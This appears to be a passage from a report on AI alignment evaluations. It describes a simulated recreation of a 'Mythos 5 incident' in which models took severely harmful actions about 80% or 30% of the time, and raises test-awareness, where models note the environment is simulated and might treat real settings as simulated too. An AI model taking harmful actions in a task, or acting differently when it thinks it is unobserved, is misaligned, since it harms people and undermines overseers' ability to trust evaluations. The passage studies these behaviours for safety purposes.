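The researchers then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested more models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would knowingly harm anyone. The figure could also be too low if the models would convince themselves that the real internet was simulated too.

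Anthropic's released models have generally improved over time on a separate test of biased reasoning. Anthropic found that adding more training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on this test, which may explain part of the improvement. This is better evidence on independence than a correlation across models, because the researchers changed one thing in training and observed the effect. It indicates that developers can improve a model's conduct through targeted training, without waiting for general progress. To show that they can change alignment separately from capability, developers would also have to measure the model's other abilities before and after the same training.
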